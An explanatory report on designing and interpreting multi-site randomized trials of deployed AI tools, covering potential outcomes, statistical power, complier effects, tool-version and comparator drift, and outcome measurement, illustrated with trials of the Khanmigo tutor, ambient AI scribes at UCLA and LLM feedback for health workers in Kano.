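# Multi-Site Trials of Deployed AI: Measuring Effects Across Different Workplaces, Schools and Clinics

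## What a multi-site trial measures

A multi-site trial of an AI tool is an experiment that runs in several firms, schools or clinics at once. Researchers randomly assign some people, or some groups of people, to get the tool while the rest carry on without it, then compare the two sides, called the arms of the trial. The tool is usually an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. It might draft a doctor's notes, tutor a pupil in algebra or suggest replies to a call-center worker. Unlike in a laboratory study, participants have the tool during ordinary work, with their usual deadlines and colleagues.

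A site is a place with its own management and routines. A hospital, a secondary school and a software firm would be three sites, while three wards under the same managers and rules would normally be one. A multi-site trial can estimate a tool's average effect and how much that effect varies between sites. Both estimates depend on an exact definition of the effect.

### One clinician, two outcomes

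Suppose a clinician would spend 50 minutes writing up her visits tomorrow with an AI assistant and 60 minutes without one. Statisticians call these two numbers her potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0), respectively. The effect of the assistant on her is Y(1) − Y(0), or −10 minutes. Nobody can observe both numbers, because tomorrow she will either have the assistant or not. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) starts from this problem. Letting her use the assistant on Monday and go without it on Tuesday doesn't fully solve the problem, since Tuesday brings different patients and she may have picked up a habit on Monday.

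Researchers can estimate the average effect over many people, but not the effect on each individual. Here are four invented clinicians, with numbers that no real researcher could fully observe.

| Clinician | Minutes without, Y(0) | Minutes with, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| B | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| C | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| D | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Average | 90 | 80 | −10 |

Suppose the clinicians choose whether to use the assistant, and only the two slowest writers, C and D, do. Users then average 105 minutes a day and non-users 70, so the assistant seems to add 35 minutes, although it slows nobody down.

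If a researcher instead picks the two users at random, there are six possible pairs, and the difference between users and non-users is −55, −30, −15, −5, +10 or +35 minutes, depending on the pair. These differences average exactly −10, the true effect. A single draw can still be badly wrong. C and D have a one in six chance of being picked together, whereas under self-selection they would always be the users. Including more people reduces the error from chance but not the bias from self-selection.

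An American job-training program shows how large the error can be in real data. In the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a plain comparison of trainees with people outside the program gives an estimated effect on earnings of −$8,506. Adjusting for background characteristics changes the estimate to +$1,068. The program also ran as a randomized experiment, and Athey and Imbens estimate an effect of +$1,794 from those data.

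### How far luck can mislead

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random assignment to the next. For the four clinicians it is 28.6 minutes, far too large to detect an effect of 10 minutes. Researchers in a real trial see only one assignment, so they estimate the standard error from the spread of outcomes within each arm. They divide each arm's variance by its number of people, add the two results and take the square root. This estimate tends to be slightly too large when the tool helps some people more than others, because nobody can observe how individual effects vary.

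A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If researchers built intervals this way in many trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the training program, the standard error is $671, so the interval runs from roughly $480 to $3,110. The program almost certainly raised earnings, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

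Before a trial starts, its planners want to know its statistical power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. By convention they ask for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. With δ for the effect they hope to detect, σ for the standard deviation of the outcome (its typical spread between people) and equal arms, the formula that Athey and Imbens derive for the total number of people reduces to

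N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (δ/σ)²

If note-writing time has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a trial needs about 280 clinicians to detect a saving of 10 minutes a day and about 1,130, four times as many, to detect a saving of 5 minutes. These counts assume that clinicians are randomized individually. A trial that randomizes whole clinics needs more clinicians.

### Having the tool and using it

Handing someone an assistant does not make them open it. Some clinicians in the tool arm will ignore it, and some in the control arm will find a similar product on their own. Suppose a large trial ends like this:

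- Clinicians assigned the assistant: 60% use it, and the arm averages 84 minutes a day on notes.
- Clinicians assigned to carry on as before: 10% use one anyway, and the arm averages 90 minutes.
- Effect of assignment: 84 − 90 = −6 minutes. Difference in use: 60% − 10% = 50 points. Ratio: −6 / 0.50 = −12 minutes.

The −6 is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned the tool, whether or not people use it. The −12 is the complier effect, the effect of using the tool among people who use it because they were randomly assigned it.

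The division works because only some clinicians change their use of the assistant in response to random assignment. One in ten would use it either way (always-takers), four in ten would use it under neither assignment (never-takers), and the remaining half would use it only if assigned to it (compliers). If assignment can change someone's notes only by changing whether they use the assistant, always-takers and never-takers contribute nothing to the gap between the arms. The −6 gap therefore comes entirely from the compliers, whose average effect is −12.

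That "if" is a strong assumption, which economists call the exclusion restriction, and randomization does not guarantee it. Suppose everyone in the tool arm attended a training session that taught even the never-takers to write shorter notes, saving them 2 minutes a day. The never-takers would then account for 0.8 of the 6 minutes, and the compliers' gain would be 10.4 minutes, not 12. The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of their assignment, which Athey and Imbens find very plausible when the treatment itself is randomly assigned. It further assumes that one clinician's assistant does not affect other clinicians' notes, and that assignment changes how many clinicians use the tool, since otherwise the divisor is zero.

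Which number matters depends on the decision. The intention-to-treat effect of −6 is the relevant one for a clinic chain that would buy licenses and let staff choose whether to use the tool, provided they would take it up about as often as they did in the trial. Athey and Imbens warn that uptake often changes once a treatment has proved effective, which changes the intention-to-treat effect. They write that the effect of use presumably carries over better, though no formal result proves this. The effect of use also covers only the compliers. If the chain made the assistant compulsory, the never-takers would have to use it too, and the trial provides no information on how it would affect them.

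Comparing users with non-users, or dropping everyone who did not follow their random assignment, lets the choices of clinicians C and D help determine who is in each group again.

### Why test scores are no substitute

Most of the figures developers publish about their models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark score describes only the model, so it doesn't measure the model's effect on a person, which is the difference between their outcome with the model and their outcome without it, Y(0). A model that diagnoses 95% of test cases correctly adds little for a clinician who already gets those cases right, while a much weaker model may help a great deal with work that nobody had time to do.

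The score may not describe the product that people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the programming interface (API) and the ordinary chatbot, and found that accuracy, consistency on repeated questions and the ranking of the systems could all differ between the two. The 95% figure comes from a case in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), and it holds when the model receives complete patient information in a single prompt. The benchmark assumes that users write such prompts and then follow the advice. Hospitals have had this problem before, with a widely deployed alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), the alarm did well in its developer's validation but missed 67% of cases in use.

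Schools offer good examples of other ways ordinary use differs from a test. Most of the evidence on schools here comes from *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for Stanford's AI Hub for Education.

People choose when to use a tool. After ChatGPT's release, students on one mathematics platform spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on graph problems they could not. Later, under supervision, they did relatively worse on the problems that were easy to paste.

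Effects also depend on routines. In a trial with 6,997 pupils in 20 American schools, adding an AI tutor to a practice program raised scores on practiced material only where pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

Some effects appear only after a task is finished, so a trial that ends with the task can miss them. Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for those who worked without it, but they scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

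Laboratory experiments compare people with and without a tool, so they measure a real effect, but usually on a short task the researcher chose. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that over 70% of experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were about 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a rollout they did not control. The studies cover different tools and workers, so the decline does not measure precisely how much laboratory experiments overstate gains, but it suggests that a buyer should not base a budget on laboratory results.

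### How little causal evidence there is

Few studies of AI in schools offer strong causal evidence. At the end of June 2026, the Stanford repository held 1,686 relevant papers, and Walker and colleagues judged that 52 of them met that standard. Schwartz (2026) reported the review in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, published in Education Week that November. The count in the March edition was 20, and Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) noted there that much of the research took place in constrained conditions, such as a single 20-minute session.

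The 52 studies are those that met the reviewers' standards, so they don't include every existing trial. Of the 868 papers added to the repository for the November edition, 201 were randomized trials or quasi-experiments (which use a carefully chosen comparison group instead of random assignment), and 32 met the standards. An LLM did most of the first screening, so the reviewers may have missed a few good studies. Most of the new studies took place in colleges and universities.

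Many of the 52 are also small. One had 20 participants, which by the formula above gives it 80% power only for effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. An eight-week trial of an AI tutor with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with the same power would take about 470 people, even if each were randomized individually.

Combining weak studies does not fix their flaws. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of meta-analyses, which combine the results of other studies, on AI in education. All 39 were positive, and the audit found serious flaws in this literature that peer review had missed.

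### Two sites, one average

Suppose a firm has two call centers of equal size. With an AI assistant, each worker at the first closes 10 more tickets a week and each worker at the second closes 2 fewer, so the average effect is +4. A license costs as much per week as 3 tickets are worth. If the firm knows only the average, it buys licenses for everyone and nets the value of 1 ticket per worker each week. If it knows the effect at each center, it buys them only for the first and nets 3.5 per worker across the firm, and the second center avoids a tool that slows its work.

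The average effect depends on whether the trial averages over workers or sites. If the first center has 300 workers and the second 100, the mean effect per worker is +7 and the mean per site is still +4. The per-worker figure suits a firm adding up its total output. The per-site figure is closer to what the manager of a single center would want if they don't know which of the two their center resembles.

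A trial can only estimate the true effect at each site. If each center's estimate had a standard error of 8, the gap of 12 tickets between them could easily be chance, so telling real variation from noise takes more sites, more people, or both. Effects also don't always vary much between sites. Athey and Imbens cite an analysis of seven randomized experiments on microfinance, small loans to poor households, whose results were remarkably consistent.

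### What a design has to settle

Suppose a hospital group wants to try a note-writing assistant in twelve clinics. "Does it save time?" is too vague a question for a trial. The planners need an estimand, the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate, which specifies whose outcome is measured, under which treatment, compared with what, and when. They could compare the assistant with typing by hand, older dictation software or a human scribe, and the time saved would differ for each. They could randomize individual clinicians or whole clinics, and introduce the tool on a single day or clinic by clinic over a year. They also have to decide whether to measure in the second week, while people are still learning the tool, or in the ninth month, when some have organized their day around it and others have stopped using it.

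The planners also need to decide how precisely they must know the spread of effects across the twelve clinics, because the best trial for measuring the spread may not be the best one for measuring the average. They will also want to know whether the result holds in a clinic that did not volunteer. Randomization cannot guarantee that, as Athey and Imbens point out, because people who agree to take part in an experiment may differ from those who refuse. Non-randomized studies have the same weakness. Athey and Imbens think it helps to run experiments in several settings that differ in their populations, and perhaps in the treatment itself.

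## What counts as the treatment: tool version, actual use and the alternative

The treatment in a trial of deployed AI consists of a particular version and interface of a tool, how people use it, and what the control arm does instead. If any of these changes, the trial estimates a different effect, even if the product keeps the same name.

A hypothetical clinician writes up her day's visits in 44 minutes if she opens an AI assistant for every visit and in 52 minutes if she opens it for half of them. The assistant's effect on her depends on what she would otherwise do.

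| Without the assistant she would | Minutes | Effect if she opens it for every visit | Effect if she opens it for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| type by hand | 60 | −16 | −8 |
| use dictation software | 52 | −8 | 0 |
| use another AI product | 46 | −2 | +6 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 16 minutes saved, and a clinic that already pays for another AI product could still lose 6.

### One name, several versions

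If we write the clinician's outcome with the assistant as a single number, Y(1), we assume that her outcome would be the same with any version she might receive in the trial. That is, Y(1, v) = Y(1, w) for any two such versions v and w, where Y(1, v) is her outcome with version v. Statisticians call this assumption consistency, or no hidden versions of treatment. Versions can still differ in ways that don't affect her outcome, such as the color of a button.

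Suppose a vendor replaces the model halfway through a year-long trial, and the assistant saves 12 minutes a day before the change and 2 after it. The trial's estimate will be about 7 minutes. Because the trial is randomized, that is a valid estimate of the average over the year, but neither version saves 7 minutes, and clinics that subscribe the next year will get the one that saves 2.

The interface can matter as much as the model. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues that gave high-school pupils GPT-4 either as an open chatbot or as a tutor with guardrails. While they had the tool, both groups did better than a group without AI. On later exams without the tool, the open-chatbot group did worse than the group that had never had AI. The guardrails mostly removed this harm but produced no clear gain.

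A tool's speed can be part of its version. In their own trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues used NUMI, a mathematics practice platform built for research, and heavy traffic slowed the site early in the week. The AI tutor needed more exchanges with the server than the ordinary exercises did, so the delays probably hurt it more. Its effect on whether pupils got the next question right after a mistake was larger on Thursday and Friday than on Tuesday and Wednesday. But teachers chose their own day, so the classes may also have differed.

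### The Khanmigo trial

Khan Academy is a nonprofit that offers mathematics exercises and videos online. Its LLM tutor, Khanmigo, asks guiding questions and withholds answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the two together for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The schools already ran daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for pupils who were behind in mathematics. In each school the researchers picked one or two of the three grades at random, and those grades spent the sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual sessions.

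Each cluster was one grade within a school, and there were 53 clusters, 28 with the program and 25 without. Of the 20 schools in scope, the researchers dropped two, one because staff had moved pupils between grades against the random assignment and the other because it had too few staff to run the sessions. The data consist of 6,902 student-terms, each covering one pupil in one term with a mathematics score at the start and end.

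Pupils in grades assigned to the program gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than pupils in control grades (standard error 0.6). A more cautious calculation that allows for the modest number of clusters gives a p-value of 0.051, so the evidence that the program helped at all is fairly good but not overwhelming. The gain over a school year was about 0.06 standard deviations with both years pooled, 0.02 in the first year and about 0.08 in the second. The first-year estimate is indistinguishable from zero, though the difference between the years could also be chance.

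These are intention-to-treat effects, and many pupils left the sessions partway through. In the second year, pupils in the program grades spent about 61% of their terms in remediation, and dividing the effect by that share gives 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of participation. This estimate is too high if pupils kept benefiting from the program after they left.

### What the pupils did with the tutor

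Pupils in the program practiced on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, roughly what its developer recommends. They used its AI tutor, Khanmigo, much less. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercise records for 563 pupils in the second year and found that 96% had written to Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

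About 39% of the messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The bare answers are hard to interpret because a tutor that asks questions encourages short replies, and a pupil who types "48" may or may not have thought much about the problem.

Use also depends on the setting. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, only around 15% of students who have access to Khanmigo engage with it. That figure and the 96% probably don't measure quite the same thing, but the trial used the tutor in a compulsory, supervised session, and a school that only handed out accounts should expect less use. So the treatment in Tennessee was half an hour a week of practice at each pupil's own level, with access to a tutor that most pupils did not use most of the time.

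### Why the trial cannot isolate the AI

Oreopoulos and Low tested a program that combined Khan Academy's exercises, a practice path set from each pupil's test scores, and the AI tutor. In the control sessions, four of the 18 schools used no practice software, four used only software and ten mixed software with teaching. The control software included adaptive programs without conversational AI. The effect of 1.3 percentile ranks is therefore an average over several different comparisons.

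Looking only at schools whose control grades used software would not isolate the tutor's effect. Schools chose their own remedial methods, so those that chose software may differ from the rest in other ways. The control software also set its exercises differently from Khan Academy, so the tutor would not be the only difference between the treatment and control grades.

The researchers compared their result with a separate, non-randomized study of Khan Academy without the tutor. That study found an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The Tennessee figure is 0.0072 per hour, with a standard error of 0.0040. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the tutor isn't needed to explain the achievement data. That is fair, but given the standard error, the data are also consistent with a tutor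 that doubled the average gain per hour.

Dividing the effect by use does not help either. The researchers could divide it by hours of practice, skills mastered or conversations with the tutor, and each would give a plausible "effect of use". Per weekly conversation, the effect comes to 0.04 standard deviations over a year. But that calculation credits the tutor with everything the extra practice achieved, which violates the exclusion restriction. In *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*, an analysis plan written after four of the five terms, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) call the complier effect "a bundle" of platform use and any changes in teaching that came with it.

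The effect of the whole bundle is still the right estimand for a school district deciding whether to buy the program, which costs about $15 per pupil per year. A developer cannot use it to decide whether to improve the tutor or the exercises.

### A tutor that changed in January

For the first four terms, pupils had to click a chat icon to open Khanmigo. On January 29, 2026, between the fourth and fifth terms, Khan Academy made it open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged the tutor, either after a mistake or otherwise, or in how many messages they sent once they started.

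Those measures count only what pupils sent, so a pupil who read the tutor's opening words and typed nothing would count as not having used it. The records therefore don't rule out an effect on reading.

The fifth term also had the largest estimated effect on scores, 0.074 standard deviations compared with 0.005 to 0.038 in the other four. This doesn't show that the new interface made the program more effective, because the differences between the five terms are no larger than chance would produce. Pupils still in the sessions also practiced more that term than in any other, and every program grade got the new interface at once, so no group stayed on the old one for comparison.

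### Pupils who left the sessions

Pupils left remediation when their scores rose far enough, and by the last term 40% of the sample had left. Once a pupil had entered the sessions, Oreopoulos and Low included them in the analysis for every later term in which they had test scores, even after they left.

For example, suppose each arm has three pupils who would score 20, 26 and 34 without the program, and anyone who scores above 30 leaves remediation. The program adds 6 points to the middle pupil's score and nothing to the others, so the program arm scores 20, 32 and 34, a true average gain of 2 points. If the researchers analyzed only pupils still in remediation, they would compare one program pupil, who scored 20, with two control pupils, who scored 20 and 26. The program would appear to lower the average score by 3 points, because the pupil it helped has left remediation and is excluded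 from the analysis.

The trial data show signs of this. In the full sample, the two arms had similar mathematics scores at the start of each term. When the researchers kept only pupils still in remediation, the program arm started 0.088 standard deviations lower, a gap too large to put down to chance. The estimated effect hardly changed (0.039 against 0.040 standard deviations per term), but the researchers could not have counted on that beforehand. Keeping all pupils in the analysis dilutes the estimated effect, because the average includes pupils who no longer get the program.

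Analyzing only current users is a problem for any tool that people stop using once it has worked. If a firm gives an AI coach to new call-center staff until they meet a target, analyzing only the staff still being coached would leave out everyone who has met it.

### Two scribes at one health system

The Khanmigo trial tested one product, which changed during the trial. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UCLA Health in California that tested two ambient AI scribes, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the visit note. The trial randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or usual care for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025.

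Physicians in the Nabla arm cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to usual care, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. Physicians in the DAX arm cut theirs by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase. How often physicians used the tools doesn't explain the gap, since they used DAX in more of their visits (33.5%) than Nabla (29.5%).

Nabla clearly beat usual care and DAX did not, but that does not prove that the two products differ, because the DAX interval includes savings of up to 9.4%, almost as large as the Nabla estimate. The preprint of the trial, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares them directly. Physicians with Nabla cut their time by 7.8% relative to those with DAX, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%, which only just excludes zero.

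A second trial makes a real difference between products more plausible. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two scribes, labelled A and B, in random order. They spent 3.2 fewer minutes a day on notes with B than with A, and the interval, 1.5 to 4.9 minutes, excludes zero.

If UCLA had pooled its two arms, it would have found a saving of roughly 5.6%, which describes neither product. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, a study at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), did pool products, treating access to either of two commercial scribes as the same exposure. A follow-up analysis of the UCLA trial, registered as *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience in outpatient clinical encounters*, also combines the two arms.

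Two scribes can be pooled as one version of the treatment when the outcome is burnout, even if they count as two versions when the outcome is time. At UCLA, scores on a burnout and working-conditions scale that spans 40 points rose by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla. Chowdhury and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in burnout between the two products they tested.

The usual-care arm changed too. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that raw time per note fell by 41 seconds for physicians with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, and by 18 seconds for those without a scribe over the same period. A hospital that compared only its Nabla users' times before and after would have credited the scribe with all 41 seconds.

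### Access, prompting and required use

The Khanmigo trial measured the effect of giving pupils access to a tutor, which differs from the effect of prompting or requiring them to use it. A trial can separate these effects with four arms that all use the same practice software. One has no AI tutor, one has a tutor that pupils can open from an icon, one has a tutor that prompts pupils after a mistake, and one requires pupils to work through the tutor's questions before they continue.

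The difference between the icon arm and the arm without AI is the effect of access, and the difference between the icon arm and the arm where the tutor speaks up is the effect of prompting. The arm with required use also covers the never-takers, who don't use the tutor when they have the choice.

More use of a tool doesn't necessarily lead to more learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in American elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged pupils to engage with an AI literacy platform, which increased use but not achievement. The extra use that encouragement produces may be less beneficial than the use people choose for themselves.

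The NUMI trial comes closest to isolating the effect of an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned over 6,000 middle-school pupils to the platform with or without the tutor, and all pupils got the same videos, exercises and worked solutions. Separately, they assigned half the pupils to the three-in-a-row rule described in the previous section. The tutor stepped in after a pupil's first mistake without waiting for a question. Among pupils who had both the tutor and the rule, about 42% typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics, and on average they went through 2.3 guided walkthroughs in the first exercise.

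A week later, 40.2% of pupils with the tutor and the rule answered a question on the first exercise's material correctly, against 37.0% of those with the rule alone. This difference is suggestive at best (p = 0.065). The rule by itself produced no detectable gain, although it made pupils practice more. The lesson lasted one class period and the later test had only four questions, so the trial is more useful as an example of how to isolate a tutor's effect than as an estimate of its size.

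Extra arms require many more pupils. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two arms takes about 1,570 pupils in each, or about 6,300 for four arms, if researchers randomize pupils individually. The whole Khanmigo program produced gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in a year, and the differences between access, prompting and required use would probably be smaller. Most trials can therefore measure how prompting changes use, which logs record precisely, but are too small to detect how it changes learning.

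### Freezing the tool or letting it change

Planners can ask a vendor to keep the tool unchanged during the trial. This makes consistency much safer to assume, and if the effect fades, the planners can rule out an update as the cause. But the tested version may no longer be on sale when the results appear. In late June 2026, weeks after the trial's last tests, Khan Academy began replacing the version that Oreopoulos and Low had tested. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan describes the new version as prompting pupils to explain their thinking.

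If the tool is allowed to change, the estimand becomes the effect of subscribing to a product that its vendor keeps updating. This is often the more useful estimand for buyers, since they would be paying for a subscription. But it requires a record of what changed and when, which can be hard to get. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, an observational study at a European health provider, at least gives the product's version numbers, 1.0 to 1.1, over a year and a half. A copy of the UCLA trial's registration on Syfrah describes Nabla as using language models "like" GPT-4, which doesn't identify the exact model that drafted the notes.

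A third option is to randomize the update. If Khan Academy had switched the tutor to open automatically in 14 of the 28 program clusters and held the change back in the others for one term, Oreopoulos and Low could have compared the two interfaces in the same weeks. Fourteen clusters a side would have been too few to detect a small difference in test scores, but enough to detect a large change in use, measured by messages to the tutor.

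### When the control arm gets AI too

The control arm's "usual care" or "usual teaching" can also change during a trial, which is called comparator drift. It differs from contamination, where people in the control arm get the tool under test. Contamination was negligible in Tennessee because control pupils spent a fraction of a minute a week on Khan Academy. But the platform's logs do not record whether pupils asked ChatGPT for help at home.

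Suppose an AI assistant saves 10 minutes a day for anyone who uses it, and 80% of the tool arm uses it. At first nobody in the control arm uses AI, so the tool arm saves an average of 8 minutes a day more than the control arm. A year later, 60% of the control arm uses a rival product that saves just as much time, and the difference falls to 2 minutes, even though the assistant still saves each user 10 minutes.

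A manager who bought licenses today would gain the 2 minutes, given what staff already use. The 8 minutes are closer to the effect of AI compared with no AI. If the trial doesn't record the steady drift in between, it gives an average of about 5 minutes, which doesn't estimate either effect.

In medicine, the control condition may already have drifted considerably. UCSF began offering AI scribes to its 2,018 attending physicians in August 2023 and rolled them out broadly from March 2024. A trial of a new scribe started there in 2025, with "usual care" as its control, would largely compare one scribe with another. UCLA ran its trial before rolling out its chosen scribe across the whole system, which was probably its last easy chance to include an arm without a scribe.

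In Hamilton County, the NUMI practice week of March 23–27, 2026 fell inside the last term of the Khanmigo trial, so some Khanmigo control pupils probably spent a class period with a different AI tutor. Because NUMI assigned pupils individually, the program and control grades should have had about the same exposure, and a single class period could hardly change a term's result. A district-wide contract for another AI tutor would have been a more serious problem.

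Forbidding AI in the control arm is rarely practical, and impossible where people refuse to work without it. Planners can give the control arm a defined alternative, as in the NUMI trial, where the control arm used the same software without the tutor. Where they can't, they should ask people in both arms every month which AI tools they use, including ones their employer or school didn't supply, and report the effect for each period alongside those rates of use.

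## Outcomes that mean the same at every site

After settling the treatment and the comparator, planners choose what to measure. A final outcome is what the buyer of the tool ultimately wants, such as healthier patients, pupils who can solve problems unaided, or more output. A process outcome is a step toward a final outcome, such as a more complete note or a faster reply. An activity trace is a record that software keeps while people work, such as how many minutes a note was open.

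Whether a measure is a final outcome depends on the decision. Minutes spent on notes are a final outcome for a clinic that wants its doctors to finish earlier, but only a trace for a clinic that wants better treatment.

### When a stand-in is good enough

Hospital admissions are rare in primary care and a pupil's final exam may be a year away, so trials often measure a process outcome instead of the final one. This works if changing the process is known to change the final outcome, if the tool has no other important effect on that outcome, and if researchers measure the process the same way in both arms. Prescribing the right drug to a patient with a positive malaria test is a good stand-in for recovery, because earlier research has linked the two.

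Raising a score may not improve an outcome that it correlates with. Suppose clinicians whose notes score 80 out of 100 miss 10% of diagnoses, and those whose notes score 60 miss 20%. An assistant then raises everyone's notes to 80. If the first group scored higher because they were more careful, the assistant has improved only the writing, and the less careful clinicians will still miss 20%.

A note score also combines qualities that can move in opposite directions. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, each with one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes did better on thoroughness and organization but slightly worse on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Eighteen pairs are too few to establish such a small difference in accuracy,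 but a trial that reported only the total would hide it.

Activity logs are good evidence of whether people use a tool, but weaker evidence of what they gain from it. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a non-randomized comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who did not. The scribe users spent less time on documentation, but their time in the electronic health record outside working hours did not differ significantly, so the logs are not clear evidence that they had more free time in the evenings. Logs of office assistants such as Microsoft Copilot have the same limit, since time saved on email may not lead to better work.

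### Two plans for every patient in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) uses several measures to judge care plans for the same patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. A clinic physician then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. Because no patient was treated according to a health worker's plan, the study measures the quality of the plans, not what happened to patients.

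Every patient has both a draft and a revised plan, so the researchers could compare the two directly without relying on two groups of patients being alike. But no health worker revised a plan without the LLM, so some of any improvement could come from thinking again rather than from the LLM.

The study covered 660 visits, 21 health workers and eight physicians. The physicians rated the two plans, labelled A and B, without being told which was which. The order was meant to be random, but for the first few weeks a software fault always put the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used ratings only from the 491 later visits, 450 of which had been rated. Physicians were more likely to mark an error in whichever plan they read first, by an estimated 2.7 percentage points, three times the estimated effect of the LLM. If the fault had lasted throughout the study, the LLM would have appeared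 to cut errors by about 3.6 points, mostly because of the reading order.

The table gives the main results, with standard errors in brackets. The last three rows count tests that health workers ordered for patients who turned out not to have the condition.

| Yardstick | Patients | Before LLM feedback | Change after it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors: plan contains an error | 59 | 63% | −15.8 (4.4) |
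| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | 93% | −3.6 (4.8) |
| On-site physicians, all rated patients | 450 | 64% | −0.9 (1.6) |
| Unneeded malaria tests | 575 | 52% | −3.8 (1.3) |
| Unneeded urinary infection tests | 354 | 7% | +3.7 (1.2) |
| Unneeded anemia tests | 449 | 8% | +5.1 (1.2) |

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported after 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them provide better care. The on-site physicians found slightly fewer plans with missing medications (down 2.5 percentage points from 38%), but also more tests of no clinical use.

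Laboratory results showed no clear reduction in missed cases. Health workers had ordered anemia tests for almost none of the patients with anemia, and the 27 tests they added after LLM feedback found one more case. For another patient, the LLM's feedback was to confirm malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

### Why the yardsticks disagreed

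The academic doctors reviewed only 59 patients, whom the researchers had picked because the on-site physicians rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. This selection explains why the physicians found errors in 93% of these plans, but not why the two groups disagreed about the LLM, since both rated the same patients. The academics judged the assisted plan less harmful more often than the unassisted plan, by 25 points. The on-site physicians leaned the other way by 7 points, with a standard error of 12.

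When Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases by hand, most of the gap seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM led health workers to do more for these patients, and the academics expected more benefit from the extra care than the physicians did. The researchers' prompt for the LLM described hypertension as "a low priority" unless there were signs of severe heart disease, which is closer to the physicians' view.

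The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came in with a painful knee would keep taking blood pressure pills. The study did not follow up patients treated under either plan, so it cannot show who was right. The physicians' ratings are probably the better guide to what patients needed that day.

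The laboratory results don't contradict the academics either, because tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia cannot detect better care for blood pressure. The study also took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

The quality of the advice helps explain why so many revisions achieved so little. The LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient. The researchers had GPT-5 compare them with the physician's plan, and found that 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, while 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those were improvements by this standard, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones.

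### When the tool writes the record

Many trials measure outcomes from records that the AI tool helped to write. Suppose 20% of patients in each arm have high blood pressure, and clinicians record it for 60% of these patients without the tool and 90% with it. The records will show high blood pressure in 12% of the control arm and 18% of the tool arm, although the true rate is the same in both.

In general, if e₁ and e₀ are the average measurement errors in the tool arm and the control arm,

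estimated effect = true effect + (e₁ − e₀)

Errors in measuring an outcome cancel out when they are equal in both arms of a trial, but randomization can't make them equal if the AI tool causes them to differ. Cochrane (2024), which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has its reviewers check trials for this kind of bias.

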